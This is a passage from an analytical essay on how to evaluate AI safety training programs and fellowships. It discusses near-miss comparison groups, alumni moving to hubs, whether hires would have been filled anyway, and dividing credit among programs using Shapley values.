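Kidd objected to a lottery at MATS because its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants. Kidd also thinks time is short, and didn't want to weaken a cohort for results that would take another 6 to 18 months. These are good reasons for MATS not to hold a lottery among its top applicants. They don't count against studying past cohorts, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, because no mentor has to take a different fellow. For a cohort that applied two years ago, the 18 months have already passed. The objection about mentors also doesn't apply to the many bootcamps that have no individual mentors.

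#### Fairness

Some readers thought it would be cruel to reject the best applicant by drawing lots, especially for a program that could change someone's career. Others replied that rankings near the top are mostly noise, and that a draw is fair if everyone knows the rules before they apply. One suggested giving those who lost the draw a certificate showing that they had qualified. A draw among borderline applicants seems easier to defend. An oversubscribed program has to reject the same number of people either way, and those who lose a draw know that nobody judged them worse than those admitted.

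### When hardly anyone just misses the cutoff

Programs outside the hubs often don't have many more good applicants than places, contrary to what Thomas-Walters assumed. The person who had worked with ML4Good described a bootcamp that might get 100 applications and admit only the 15 people who met its standard, though it would have taken 25 if that many had been good enough.

A near-miss study is possible even when a program admits people by an absolute standard. Start-Up Chile's school used such a standard, and researchers could study near-misses because enough companies scored close to 3.6. The ML4Good commenter also expected little difference between the 15th and 16th applicants. But if the 16th to 20th are close to the standard and the rest are far below it, each camp has only five useful near-misses. Twenty such camps would have 300 participants and 100 near-misses. Adding applicants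 with much lower scores would bring back the selection effect that the comparison is meant to remove.

AIS Collab Germany rejected almost no one, so it had no comparison group. Organizers of a course like this could choose at random who starts in spring and who starts in autumn. Everyone would get a place, and those waiting for autumn would serve as the comparison group until then. The wait is long enough to see whether participants apply for bootcamps or join local groups, but too short to learn much about jobs.

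Another possible comparison group is people who got a place but couldn't come. Fodor and Tidmarsh contacted such people for their conference study but found far too few, and one of the two researchers later suggested combining several years of conferences. Bootcamps could do the same, but they would need to record why each person dropped out, because someone who couldn't get a visa is a much better comparison than someone who took a safety job instead.

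### When rejected applicants train somewhere else

People who narrowly miss a place often try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of its roughly 2,200 applicants in 2026, or 26 percent, had applied to an earlier cohort. Others go to a different program. So people in the comparison group may have had plenty of training by the time anyone checks on their careers.

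Suppose 50 of 100 participants and 40 of 100 near-misses end up in AI safety, a difference of 10 points. If 30 of the near-misses attended another program that helped them just as much, only the other 70 went without training. The program's effect compared with no training would then be about 10 ÷ 0.7, or 14 points.

In an extreme case, two equally good fellowships could each appear to have no effect because everyone rejected by one attends the other. A funder could close either fellowship without the field losing anyone, provided the other had room for its applicants, but the field might lose dozens of people if both closed. The comparison with near-misses shows what one program adds when the others already exist, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding about that program alone.

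Organizers should keep everyone in the group where the original decision put them, and publish the share of near-misses who found other training. Near-misses who trained elsewhere are probably the most determined people in the comparison group, so leaving them out would make the program look better than it is. Near-misses who get into the same program a year later should stay in the comparison group for the same reason.

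That share will probably vary by region. Someone who narrowly misses a fellowship in London can apply to several others nearby, but according to WhiteBox, Southeast Asia had hardly any others in 2024. The same training could therefore have a larger measured effect in Manila than in London, because rejected applicants there have fewer alternatives. This would be an advantage of working outside the hubs, though it could shrink as online programs expand. A bootcamp that ran the comparison in 2024 would need to repeat it once its applicants had more programs to choose from.

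## Alumni who take jobs in the hubs, and jobs that would have been filled anyway

Suppose a comparison with near-miss applicants shows that a fellowship in Manila brought five people into AI safety. If three of them now work in London, the fellowship has done more for the field than for the Philippines. Its benefit to the field may also be small if their employers would otherwise have hired equally good people.

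### Recording where alumni live and work

An alumnus who leaves Lyon for a safety job in London may add to the worldwide field, but not to AI safety work in France. Organizers often want to claim both contributions, so they need to record where alumni work as well as what jobs they take.

ML4Good's *Autumn '26 Re-application* is a form for people who won a place at an earlier bootcamp but couldn't attend. In it, ML4Good explains that each camp should serve its own part of the world, to reduce travel and build regional communities, and asks applicants which country they live in now. If ML4Good asked its alumni the same question two years later, it would know how many had stayed in the region.

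For most purposes, it is enough to know where each alumnus lived when they applied, where they live now, where their employer is, and whether they work remotely. This table shows six invented alumni of a program for Southeast Asia, all of whom now have safety jobs.

| Alumnus | Lived when applying | Lives now | Employer | Works remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Manila | Manila | Manila | No |
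| B | Manila | London | London | No |
| C | Jakarta | Jakarta | Berkeley | Yes |
| D | Cebu | Singapore | Singapore | No |
| E | Hanoi | Berkeley | Berkeley | No |
| F | London | London | London | No |

Six of the program's alumni work in AI safety, but only A, C and D live in Southeast Asia, and only A and D work for an employer there. B and E moved to a hub. F took the course online from London, so F's job adds nothing to the region and takes no one away from it.

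Remote workers like C are easy to misclassify. A tracker who looks only at the employer would put C in Berkeley, though C may be teaching the next cohort in Jakarta. *There should be more AI safety hubs* suggests that a shared local office could make remote workers more productive and house whole remote teams. D counts as a gain if the program's region is Southeast Asia but as a loss if it is the Philippines, so the program has to define its region before it counts anyone.

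"Home" can also be ambiguous. If the Indian project manager who wrote *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* while living in Germany later took a job in Bangalore, the move would be a loss for Europe but a return to India. Organizers can avoid this ambiguity by recording where people live when they apply and, if it matters, asking separately which country they regard as home. A program that prepares people for government jobs should also ask about citizenship.

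### Where alumni have gone

The programs' own lists of successes include many jobs in the hubs. AI Safety Camp says it hosts up-and-coming researchers outside the Bay Area and London. Its 2025 appeal listed 29 jobs that alumni had taken, not counting internships and organizations they had founded. At least 11 were at five employers with headquarters in the hubs: four at Apollo Research, three at Conjecture (a London safety company), two at Redwood Research, and one each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The list also includes two founders of ACS, a research group in Prague.

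The camp doesn't regard all of these jobs as good outcomes. It considers positions at OpenAI harmful on balance and is seriously concerned about those at other companies trying to build human-level AI. The camp named the employers, so readers who disagree or are even stricter can recalculate the total.

Talos Network argues that Europe needs knowledgeable people to write and enforce its AI rules, and that its fellowship supplies them. It lists both the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute among the places where fellows now work. Someone at the UK institute may do excellent work on AI safety, and may count as European talent, but can't enforce EU law. A donor who cares about the EU's capacity would want to know how many of the 58 alumni Talos counts are in EU institutions or in organizations that work on EU policy.

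ML4Good mentions alumni at the UK institute, the European Commission, and two French organizations, CeSIA and SaferAI. So it has helped people into jobs both in a hub and near home, but the list doesn't show which is more common.

WhiteBox Research's fellows could meet its target without leaving Manila. It would count admission to MATS, which usually means moving to a hub for a few months, but also admission to SPAR or Apart's fellowship, which people can do online. Until May 2025, it also rented an office where former fellows could keep working. If its second cohort went well, it wanted to open a later one to all of Southeast Asia and fly people to Manila for a bootcamp of two to four weeks.

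None of these four programs reports how many of its alumni moved, stayed or came back. The LinkedIn profiles used in *Where do AI safety fellows go?* would be a good place to look, since most list a location. A program with 50 alumni could fill in the table above in a day and repeat this two years later to see who had returned.

### Is it good for people to leave?

People who move to a hub will probably get more done there, because they can find mentors more easily, hear about jobs before they are advertised, and work alongside experts. Some programs for people outside the hubs are designed to provide these advantages. Impact Academy's *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes full-time, in-person placements of three to six months at leading safety organizations for talented scientists and engineers from anywhere in the world. Axiom Futures, an Indian initiative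 that Impact Academy helped set up, ran a two-month fellowship in 2024 with mentors from leading labs. Its web page invited readers to meet the team at LISA, the shared office in London.

Many people can't move to a hub, though. When a commenter on Manifund suggested that WhiteBox's fellows would benefit from visiting Berkeley, Tan agreed that this was valuable for those who could afford it, but thought a good number of potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find it costly or difficult to go there. Tan wanted more hubs in other regions.

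Alumni who move to the hubs may be the people their local community most needs. *Changes in Community Dynamics*, an older essay about effective altruism groups, observed that successful local organizers were increasingly likely to get jobs at major organizations in the Bay Area or Oxford. Because these organizations depended on local groups for new recruits, hiring too many organizers at once could make the recruitment pipeline collapse, though the essay did not claim this had happened. In Melbourne, the core of a very successful rationality community (a movement that overlaps with AI safety) did leave for the Bay Area. *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* reports that people who had moved had mixed feelings about it.

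Organizers may also overestimate the loss. An organizer of Edinburgh's effective altruism group noticed a feeling in the group that Oxford was "taking" its best members, and came to think of this as tribal. Organizers hear what the people who stay are doing at meetings every month, but they don't see what those who left achieve. In Brisbane, where there are no safety organizations to work for, the organizer of an AI safety group openly tells members that it's reasonable to leave. The organizer also plans for handing over roles, as a student group would.

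#### What other kinds of migration suggest

Skilled emigration doesn't always leave the home country worse off. Some emigrants return with skills and contacts, as Taiwanese and Indian engineers did when they came home from Silicon Valley to start companies. Others stay abroad but send work, money or introductions back. The prospect of a job abroad can also persuade more people to train. Many Filipinos study nursing because they hope to work overseas, and some of them end up staying in the Philippines.

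All of this could happen in AI safety, but it isn't guaranteed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes American strength in AI as enduring and built on Chinese talent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that top researchers usually go home after a few years. Safety researchers may have even less reason to return if no employer is waiting for them. The incentive to train also has less effect when places are limited. Nursing schools can expand if more people want to become nurses, but a fellowship with 13 places will train 13 people however many apply. The hope of a job in London could still improve the applicant pool or lead more people to study the subject on their own.

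Contact with people who left is the easiest of these benefits for a program to arrange. If B, who moved from Manila to London in the invented example, mentors two fellows a year by video call, Manila has lost less than the table suggests. A program could detect this by asking alumni each year whether they have taught, mentored or hired anyone from the region.

#### A break-even calculation

Whether the field benefits when someone moves to a hub depends on how much more they would achieve there and what they would have done for others at home. Suppose a researcher would get 50 percent more done each year in London than in Manila. Over four years, moving would add the equivalent of two years of their work in Manila. If staying would bring in one additional person who is about as productive and works for more than two of those four years, the field gains more if the researcher stays.

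Most alumni would struggle to meet this standard, because few people straight out of a fellowship bring in someone who wouldn't have joined otherwise. The one or two people who run the local program would meet it much more easily. So a regional organizer has good reason to encourage most fellows to take the best job they can get, wherever it is, and to try hard to keep the person who teaches the next cohort.

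The calculation also treats each year of work as equally useful wherever it happens. *There should be more AI safety hubs* gives a reason to doubt this by arguing that too much concentration can lead to groupthink. It says the British and Bay Area communities have distinct priorities and argues that their disagreement has improved the work of both. Nobody has measured how much a third or fourth community would add.

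### When somebody else would have got the job

Wherever alumni go, the formula for people added deducts those who would have entered the field anyway (p0) and those whose jobs somebody equally good would have filled (r). Suppose a program has 20 alumni in safety jobs, and a comparison with near-misses suggests that eight of them entered the field because of the program. If half of those eight took jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone just as good, the program added four people. Estimating r from all 20 jobs could understate it, because the eight may be easier to replace than the other 12. They needed help to get in, which suggests that they were weaker candidates or at least had fewer contacts.

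Whether the field gains a person also depends on what the runner-up does next. Suppose an alumnus gets a job at a safety organization in London. If the runner-up takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains a person, though not in the job the alumnus took. If the runner-up takes a job that would have gone to a third applicant, who goes back to ordinary software work, the field stays the same size. When the number of jobs is fixed, better training can improve the quality of the people hired but can't increase the number hired.

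Replacement also affects places on fellowships, which matters for feeder programs. A WhiteBox fellow who got into MATS would almost certainly have taken a place that would otherwise have gone to someone on the waitlist. That could still be a gain if the fellow was better than that person or more likely to stay in the field, but the gain would be less than one researcher.

### Is junior talent scarce?

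r should be low if employers can't find enough good people and high if they turn good people away. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed what organizations had published about their hiring, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. This is about twice the number of full-time equivalents in the whole field in September 2025. Some people attend more than one fellowship, so the number of individuals must be lower.

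There seem to be far fewer research jobs than new fellows. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) covers three years of AI safety and security advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board, of which 1,571, or roughly 520 a year, called for research skills. That would be four or five new fellows for each research job, before counting experienced applicants. The ratio is only a rough guide, because one advertisement can be for several hires, many organizations fill jobs without advertising, and there may have been more openings in 2026 than the three-year average. Some fellows also go on to a PhD or found organizations.

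Employers' accounts of their applicants give mixed evidence on whether a job would have been filled anyway. One organization received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. A hiring manager elsewhere said that each round produced at least 20 candidates who looked qualified enough to advance immediately. But employers also reported that people with impressive resumes did surprisingly badly in work trials, and some would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. A long list of applicants therefore doesn't prove that someone as good as the person hired was available.

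MATS Research heard in its interviews about a lack of supervisors, which helps explain why there are so many complaints about a shortage despite so many applicants. Some larger organizations had supervisors to spare but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits. In both cases the number of junior jobs is more or less fixed, so an alumnus who gets one probably keeps someone else out.

A senior hire can instead create jobs, because an organization that gains an experienced researcher who can supervise three juniors may open three new positions. Senior people are also the ones employers most often say they lack. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers at more than ten organizations wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* cites two surveys in which the hardest jobs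 to fill were in senior management and operations, such as chief operating officer or chief of staff.

This is bad news for programs whose typical participant is a student, as WhiteBox's was, because their alumni compete for the jobs with the most applicants, at least at first. ML4Good's governance and strategy track, which also covers operations and field-building, may lead to jobs with less competition. Talos planned to start a separate program in 2026 for people with at least ten years of professional experience. Its early conversations with host organizations suggested that a lack of experienced people was a major bottleneck in EU AI policy, but Talos said it had not yet tested whether senior fellows would have more impact.

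Demand for juniors could fall further. Organizations told MATS Research in late 2025 that AI agents were already implementing whole software features, and that experienced engineers were much better than juniors at spotting poor design in the results. They expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. A program that estimated r from 2024 hires could therefore be too optimistic about its next cohort.

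#### What the 80,000 Hours survey does and doesn't support

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports what 38 leaders of AI safety organizations said about hiring. Its list of the best steps for people who want to improve their skills put BlueDot's courses first, Talos second and MATS third. Talos cites the survey as ranking it second for policy talent, but the list wasn't confined to policy, since it included BlueDot and MATS. 80,000 Hours didn't say how many of the 38 leaders mentioned each program.

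Employers who warmly recommend the Talos fellowship could still have had an excellent runner-up for every job that a fellow got. One reader of Talos's appeal said their biggest uncertainty about the program was whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than the people who would have got the jobs instead.

### Saving employers time

Programs have two good replies to the charge that they only change who gets a job. One is that they help employers choose whom to hire. MATS Research found that employers are most persuaded when someone they trust has worked directly with the candidate. A fellowship gives a mentor about three months to see how someone thinks and works, which an employer can't learn from an interview.

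The time saved on reading applications is fairly small. Staff who spend 30 seconds to five minutes on each of 670 applications need about 6 to 56 hours. Avoiding a bad hire saves much more, because a bad hire can take up months of a senior researcher's time. Some organizations suggested to MATS Research that programs run four-week work trials, which would produce less research but allow employers to look at four or five times as many people.

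Programs outside the hubs have a harder time offering this service. Employers give little weight to generic letters of recommendation and a lot to assessments by safety researchers they already know. An organizer in Manila may be a good judge of people but unknown to a hiring manager in Berkeley. WhiteBox partly got around this by finding three outside researchers to mentor its fellows. If such mentors used a standard format to write short assessments of each fellow's judgment, speed and independence, employers could compare them with those from other programs.

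The other reply is that filling a job sooner is worth something even if a good person would have filled it eventually. This is a version of Kidd's argument for speed from the employer's side. It's reasonable, and employers can say roughly how long they would otherwise have waited.

### Asking the hiring manager

Alumni usually have no idea who else applied for their jobs, so a program can't learn about replacement from them. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. That is close to a survey with a single question:

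**"If this person had not applied, what would you most likely have done?"**

The manager could choose between hiring someone about as good, hiring someone less good, continuing to search, and leaving the job empty. A manager who would have kept searching should also estimate how long the search would have taken.

Suppose that managers answer the question about 20 alumni, that each of them stays in the job for two years, and that the less suitable candidates would have been three quarters as productive. These numbers are invented.

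| Without the alumnus, the manager would have | Hires | Months of work gained per hire | Total months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired someone about as good | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hired someone less good | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Found someone as good three months later | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Left the job empty | 2 | 24 | 48 |

Nine of the 20 jobs would have gone to an equally good person right away and another four after a delay, so r is 45 or 65 percent, depending on whether the delayed hires count as replacements. Employers gained 90 months of extra work, equivalent to fewer than four people working for two years, but the formula gives a gain of 11 or seven people. Most of the difference comes from the five jobs that would have gone to weaker candidates. The formula counts each of these as a complete gain, although the weaker candidate would have done three quarters of the work.

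Even the 90 months can't all be credited to the program, because some of the 20 alumni would have applied for these jobs without attending. If 40 percent of them applied because of the program, and those hires were typical of the 20, the program's share would be about 36 months.

Managers' answers will be biased too. People tend to be pleased with someone they have just chosen and may remember the runner-up as worse than they seemed at the time, so it helps to ask within a week or two of the decision. A manager who likes the program might also want to do it a favor, so someone independent should send the question, preferably about all recent hires and not only alumni. Asking about all hires would also show whether alumni are harder to replace than other hires. If 45 percent of each group had an equally good runner-up, the program could not claim that its alumni fill gaps more often than other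 hires do.

A survey of successful hires can't reveal much about searches that failed. To study those, employers would have to share how long jobs stay open, how often they readvertise them, how many people apply per hire, and why some searches end without a hire. A single bootcamp can't easily collect this data, but a funder that supports both training programs and the organizations that hire from them could ask for it.

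Hardly anyone has published evidence of this kind. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours came close, reporting 15 headhunting placements in which an organization hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering. The organizations may still have had equally good candidates on their own lists, but this evidence at least comes from the employer's side of the decision.

### Jobs that need local citizenship or languages

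Alumni might be harder to replace in Brussels, or in an Asian government, than in London. The 80,000 Hours survey gives some support to this, since two of the groups that organizations found hardest to hire were European citizens who know about AI and Mandarin speakers. EU institutions normally require their staff to be EU citizens, and other government jobs may need a security clearance or a law degree. These requirements shrink the pool of people who could replace an alumnus.

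Żurek also found that at least a few governance fellowships had accepted fewer people than they had room for, which could mean that suitable applicants are scarce. If so, someone who takes one of those places isn't displacing anyone.

Brussels has plenty of young policy graduates with the right passports and several languages. They lack knowledge of AI, but that may not take long to acquire. Several respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey said that, except in technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for someone with talent or one to three years of relevant experience. A think tank that couldn't hire a Talos fellow might therefore hire a good policy graduate and send them on an online course. The employer would lose a couple of months, plus whatever the fellow had learned that the course didn't teach.

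Replacement works differently in the placements Talos pays for. A donation creates a six-month job that may not have existed otherwise, in which case the host isn't turning anyone else away. If the fellow didn't take the placement, it would most likely go to the next-best fellow on Talos's list. Talos hopes to arrange more placements in government, which it calls arguably the most valuable because they would not otherwise exist. Some institutions hesitate to take staff paid for entirely by one American donor, and the appeal was meant to raise money from other sources. If a ministry would accept a fellow only with money from those other sources, the donation would create a job. It would add a person to the field for longer than six months only if the ministry then kept the fellow on or another employer hired them.

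There is much less evidence for Asia. Żurek found 386 advertisements from public institutions on the job board, of which 215 were from the UK AI Security Institute and only a few were in Singapore. The board is in English and may miss jobs that Asian governments advertise locally, but it suggests that most regional alumni who want a public-sector safety job will find few openings near home. For example, a Filipino researcher could be irreplaceable in a safety job in Manila, but nobody has created that job yet.

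Someone who works from Manila for an organization in Berkeley competes with applicants from everywhere, and having trained in the Philippines doesn't make them harder to replace. Since r depends on the job and not on where the program was, a program can't claim a low r just because it operates outside the hubs. It has to show that its alumni took jobs with few qualified applicants. Some of those jobs may be in the hubs. For example, an organization in London that needs a Mandarin speaker could struggle to replace an alumnus from Taipei, even though Taipei would have lost a researcher.

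Talos is well placed to test whether the argument holds in Brussels. It says many of its partner organizations have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022 and regard it as their best source of full-time staff. These organizations could tell Talos what they would have done without each fellow they hired permanently, and whether the runner-up had the citizenship, languages and knowledge of AI that the job required.

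## Sharing credit when one person attended several programs

Several programs may have helped the same alumnus get a job, even a job no other applicant could have filled. Someone might join a reading group in Warsaw, attend a bootcamp the next summer, spend three months on a fellowship in London and then start work at a safety organization. All three programs can truthfully list that job among their results, so a funder who adds up their placement figures will count three people when the field has gained at most one.

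### How often programs share alumni

Of the 647 people in Clay's LinkedIn dataset, which covers nine fellowships, 139 (21.5 percent) had done more than one fellowship. The share was 32.3 percent for Talos (20 of 62 people) and 29.8 percent for ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge (25 of 84). Clay also counted nine people who went directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp, in either direction, and seven who did so between GovAI and Talos.

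When people attend several programs, MATS tends to come late. Of its 218 alumni in the data, 33 had done another fellowship before it and 15 did one afterward. At ERA, eight had done one before and 17 did one afterward, so ERA is partly a feeder program, even though it is about as hard to get into as most of the others.

If every program counted all of its alumni, these 647 people would be counted at least 786 times, which is 21 percent too many. Even within the dataset, the totals for the nine fellowships add up to 665, presumably because some people are in two of them. A single program can also count the same person twice. One reader of Clay's post found that, on average, about 10 percent of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, so adding up cohort sizes would overstate how many people MATS has trained.

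The links between programs are less reliable than the totals. Clay reports nine links between GovAI and IAPS, an American think tank, but only four of the 12 IAPS fellows in the data had done any other fellowship.

An error of a fifth is probably small compared with the error from ignoring p0. The true overlap must be larger, though, because LinkedIn profiles leave out much of what people did early on.

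### The programs people leave off their profiles

Clay warned that fellows are much less likely to mention less competitive, more junior programs. Someone who has been through MATS gains little with employers by adding that they spent two hours a week in an online discussion group. Clay also searched only for alumni of late-stage fellowships, so a person who went straight from a reading group into a job wouldn't be in the data.

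People do remember these groups when asked. In 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people whose careers it thought especially promising for the long-term future, many of them in AI safety. It found that local and university groups were among the strongest influences on several measures, alongside much larger organizations such as 80,000 Hours. But the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55 percent of the credit that went to groups, so the result may not apply to a new group in Manila. The survey also covered mostly success stories.

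Claims of sole credit are weaker when records omit the early programs a person attended. Kairos (2026) identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core safety organizations after its programs, which include SPAR, a large online research program. It attributes a large fraction of these outcomes mainly to its own work, based partly on before-and-after surveys and on the fact that many of these people had attended only Kairos programs. That may be right, but reading groups rarely appear in public records, so it is hard to confirm that someone attended nothing else.

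### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research in London, took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23. He says on his MATS profile page that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Founders have to know and trust each other, and at MATS they could get to know one another and see each other's research progress without committing to anything.

AI Safety Camp also has a claim to credit. A researcher at Apollo wrote in reply to one of the camp's funding appeals that its sixth edition had brought them into the field, that they knew of no other program that could have, and that their research at the camp still influenced Apollo's work. They added that several colleagues were alumni of the camp. An organizer went through LinkedIn profiles and found six alumni at Apollo, including its two co-founders, so the camp lists two founders and four jobs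 at Apollo among its results.

Hobbhahn attended the 2022 camp, where he and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 Americans on their moral views as a project. He joined MATS shortly afterward.

Both statements can be true, because Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence and the researcher credits the camp with their own career. Apollo might not exist without MATS, but the researcher might still be doing safety work elsewhere. If the researcher hadn't attended the camp, Apollo might have hired someone else. Both programs could also have been necessary for the same result, if the founders needed MATS to form a team and the team needed an idea that one member had developed at the camp.

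If MATS took credit for every job at Apollo and the camp took credit for its six alumni there, adding the two claims together would count those six people twice. Neither program's statement shows that all six would otherwise have left the field. Hobbhahn had done independent alignment research before founding Apollo, and the camp's list doesn't show what the camp contributed to the company's founding.

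Timaeus is a similar case. The camp lists two jobs at this research organization, whose founder also attended MATS. In the MATS alumni survey, the founder was more cautious than Hobbhahn, saying that a research agenda like Timaeus's would probably have emerged anyway but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year.

### Ways to divide the credit

Programs usually take full credit for each of their alumni. This is simple, and harmless if readers look at only one program, but it makes costs look too low. A commenter on Impact Academy's evaluation described a course, a training program and an employer that each count the same successful career when calculating their cost per career. If they spent $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 on that person, the career cost $111,000, but each would publish only its own part.

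Crediting only the last program before the job avoids double counting. Marketers do something similar when they credit a sale to the last advertisement a customer clicked. But the rule gives no credit to reading groups, and it rewards a fellowship for recruiting people whom other programs have already trained.

Splitting credit equally is almost as simple, and it gives some credit to every program a person attended. But if someone attended a one-day workshop and a six-month fellowship, each would get credit for half a success. A program's credit would also shrink whenever its alumni later attended another program, even if that program added nothing.

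#### Asking alumni to decide

Alumni know more about their own careers than any formula can capture, so one way to share credit is to ask them. Open Philanthropy asked its respondents to name the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do, then divided the number of times each factor came up by the total of 867 answers. When an answer named two things, each could count as half. Respondents also rated 34 organizations, written works and discussion groups on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot", and the survey team converted the ratings into points, with negative points for harm.

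About 62 percent of the answers to the open question fell outside the categories of named people, organizations, works and discussion groups. These answers included a supportive family and a generally altruistic outlook. So programs that divide all the credit for a career among themselves are probably claiming too much, even if their shares add up to one.

Survey results also depend on who runs the survey. Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking, because respondents knew it was running the survey and may have given it credit for groups it had only funded. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, 61 percent named it as the biggest influence on their careers and 7 percent named the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and an online forum. Yet 59 percent said that CEA had influenced them. CEA might well have got the opposite result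 if it had surveyed people at its conferences.

#### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in the 1950s for dividing a group's achievement among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when the contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

A hypothetical graduate attended a reading group (R), a bootcamp (B) and a fellowship (F) and then got a safety job. They needed the fellowship, as well as at least one of the other two to get started. In each of the six possible orders, one program completes these requirements.

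| Order of joining | Program that completes the requirements |
|---|---|
| R, B, F | F |
| B, R, F | F |
| R, F, B | F |
| B, F, R | F |
| F, R, B | R |
| F, B, R | B |

F completes them in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. R and B get 1/6 each. The orders are used to measure how much each program adds to every combination of the others, and are unrelated to when the person attended.

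A program's counterfactual credit is what would be lost if it disappeared and the others stayed. F gets 1 because the person wouldn't enter the field without it. R and B each get 0 because if either disappeared, the person would still have the other.

| Rule | R | B | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Last program only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
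| Counterfactual credit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

The counterfactual credits add up to one here, but they don't in general. If the person needed all three programs to enter the field, removing any one would have kept them out, so each program gets a credit of 1 and the three appear to have added three people. If any one program would have been enough, removing one makes no difference, so each gets 0, even though the person would not have entered the field without at least one of them.

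| What the person needed | Counterfactual credit (R, B, F) | Total | Shapley value (R, B, F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| F and at least one of R and B | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Any one of them | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

If the person would have entered the field without any program, there is no credit to divide and every program's Shapley value is zero. The rule therefore still requires an estimate of p0.

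### The case for Shapley values

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues that people who care about doing good should use Shapley values instead of counterfactual credit. They are the only rule for dividing credit that always adds up to the total, gives equal credit to contributors who play the same part, gives nothing to a contributor who never makes a difference, and ignores who came first. Because order doesn't matter, a fellowship can't take all the credit by treating the bootcamp as something that was there anyway.

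Sempere's best argument is that counterfactual credit can give donors bad incentives. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project that produces 15 units of benefit, or they can each fund a separate project that produces 10. If both choose the joint project, each can claim the full 15, because the project needed both donations. A donor who wants as much counterfactual credit as possible will therefore prefer the joint project, although the separate projects produce 20 units in total. With Shapley values, each donor gets 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both choose separate projects.

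Training programs could make the same mistake. An organizer who wants to claim impressive alumni might run another workshop for people already going through several programs, when the time would be better spent on someone nobody else is teaching.

The rule also gives an introductory program more credit when it has fewer substitutes, which may matter for programs outside the hubs. Suppose a person needs a fellowship and any one of n interchangeable introductory programs. Each introductory program then has a Shapley value of 1 ÷ (n × (n + 1)), which is 1/2 if it is the only one available and 1/12 if it is one of three. If its fellows still have few alternatives nearby, WhiteBox could deserve several times as much credit for a fellow as one of several similar courses in London.

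That calculation can, oddly, give credit to courses the person could have taken but didn't. In Sempere's example, another organization would have done a charity's work if the charity had never existed. Each gets half the credit, although only the charity did the work. By the same logic, a bootcamp in Lyon would get credit for someone who went to one in Berlin. Leaving out programs the person didn't attend avoids this, but then the calculation no longer accounts for the person's alternatives.

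#### Where one program ends and another begins

Shapley values also depend on what counts as a single contributor. If one organization ran both the reading group and the bootcamp in the main example, an analyst could treat them as one program. The person would need both that program and the fellowship, so each would get 1/2. If the analyst treats them separately, the reading group and bootcamp get only 1/3 between them, even though they taught the same person the same material. This choice matters for organizations like Kairos, which runs several programs that lead into each other. Sempere gives a similar example, in which a charity's credit for vaccinations falls from 250,000 people to about 45,000 when the government it works with is split into ten agencies.

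Costs also become harder to compare. If saving one life requires four organizations to spend $5,000 each, each can claim counterfactually to have saved a life for $5,000. Shapley values give each a quarter of the credit, which makes the cost per life $20,000. That is what saving another life would cost if all four had to spend the money again. Sempere admits that the first organization to switch to this method would look much less efficient than the rest. A small bootcamp competing for a grant would therefore have little reason to go first.

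### What a funder needs to know

A funder usually has to decide whether to support one particular program, and Shapley values can give the wrong answer. Each of the three programs gets 1/3 of the credit whether the person needed all three or any one would have been enough, but closing the reading group would lose a researcher only in the first case.

Suppose all three programs are necessary, each costs $20,000 for every researcher they jointly add, and funders value an added researcher at $50,000. If the bootcamp and the fellowship are already funded, a $20,000 grant to the reading group is a good one because it adds a whole researcher. But the reading group's Shapley value is only about $16,700, so a funder who relied on it would refuse the grant.

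Now suppose three funders, one for each program, are deciding at the same time. If each reasons that its $20,000 makes the difference between no researcher and one worth $50,000, they will all pay, spending $60,000 on something they value at $50,000. Here the Shapley value correctly implies that none of them should pay.

Sempere offers an informal proof that the total result is best when everyone maximizes Shapley value per dollar. This rule works when all the decisions are still open, but not for a funder whose partners have already committed their money. Such a funder should ask what the field would lose without this grant. Comparing alumni with near-miss applicants helps answer that question.

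Marginal effects can also mislead funders who use them to make several cuts at once. In the main example, R and B each have a counterfactual credit of zero, but B's rises to one once R closes. Funders therefore need to talk to each other, or at least recalculate after each decision.

A large funder that supports all three programs can avoid dividing credit. It can count each person once, estimate how many people the three programs together added, and compare that number with their total cost. Shapley values would be more useful for something like a prize that several programs must share.

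### What a shared register would need

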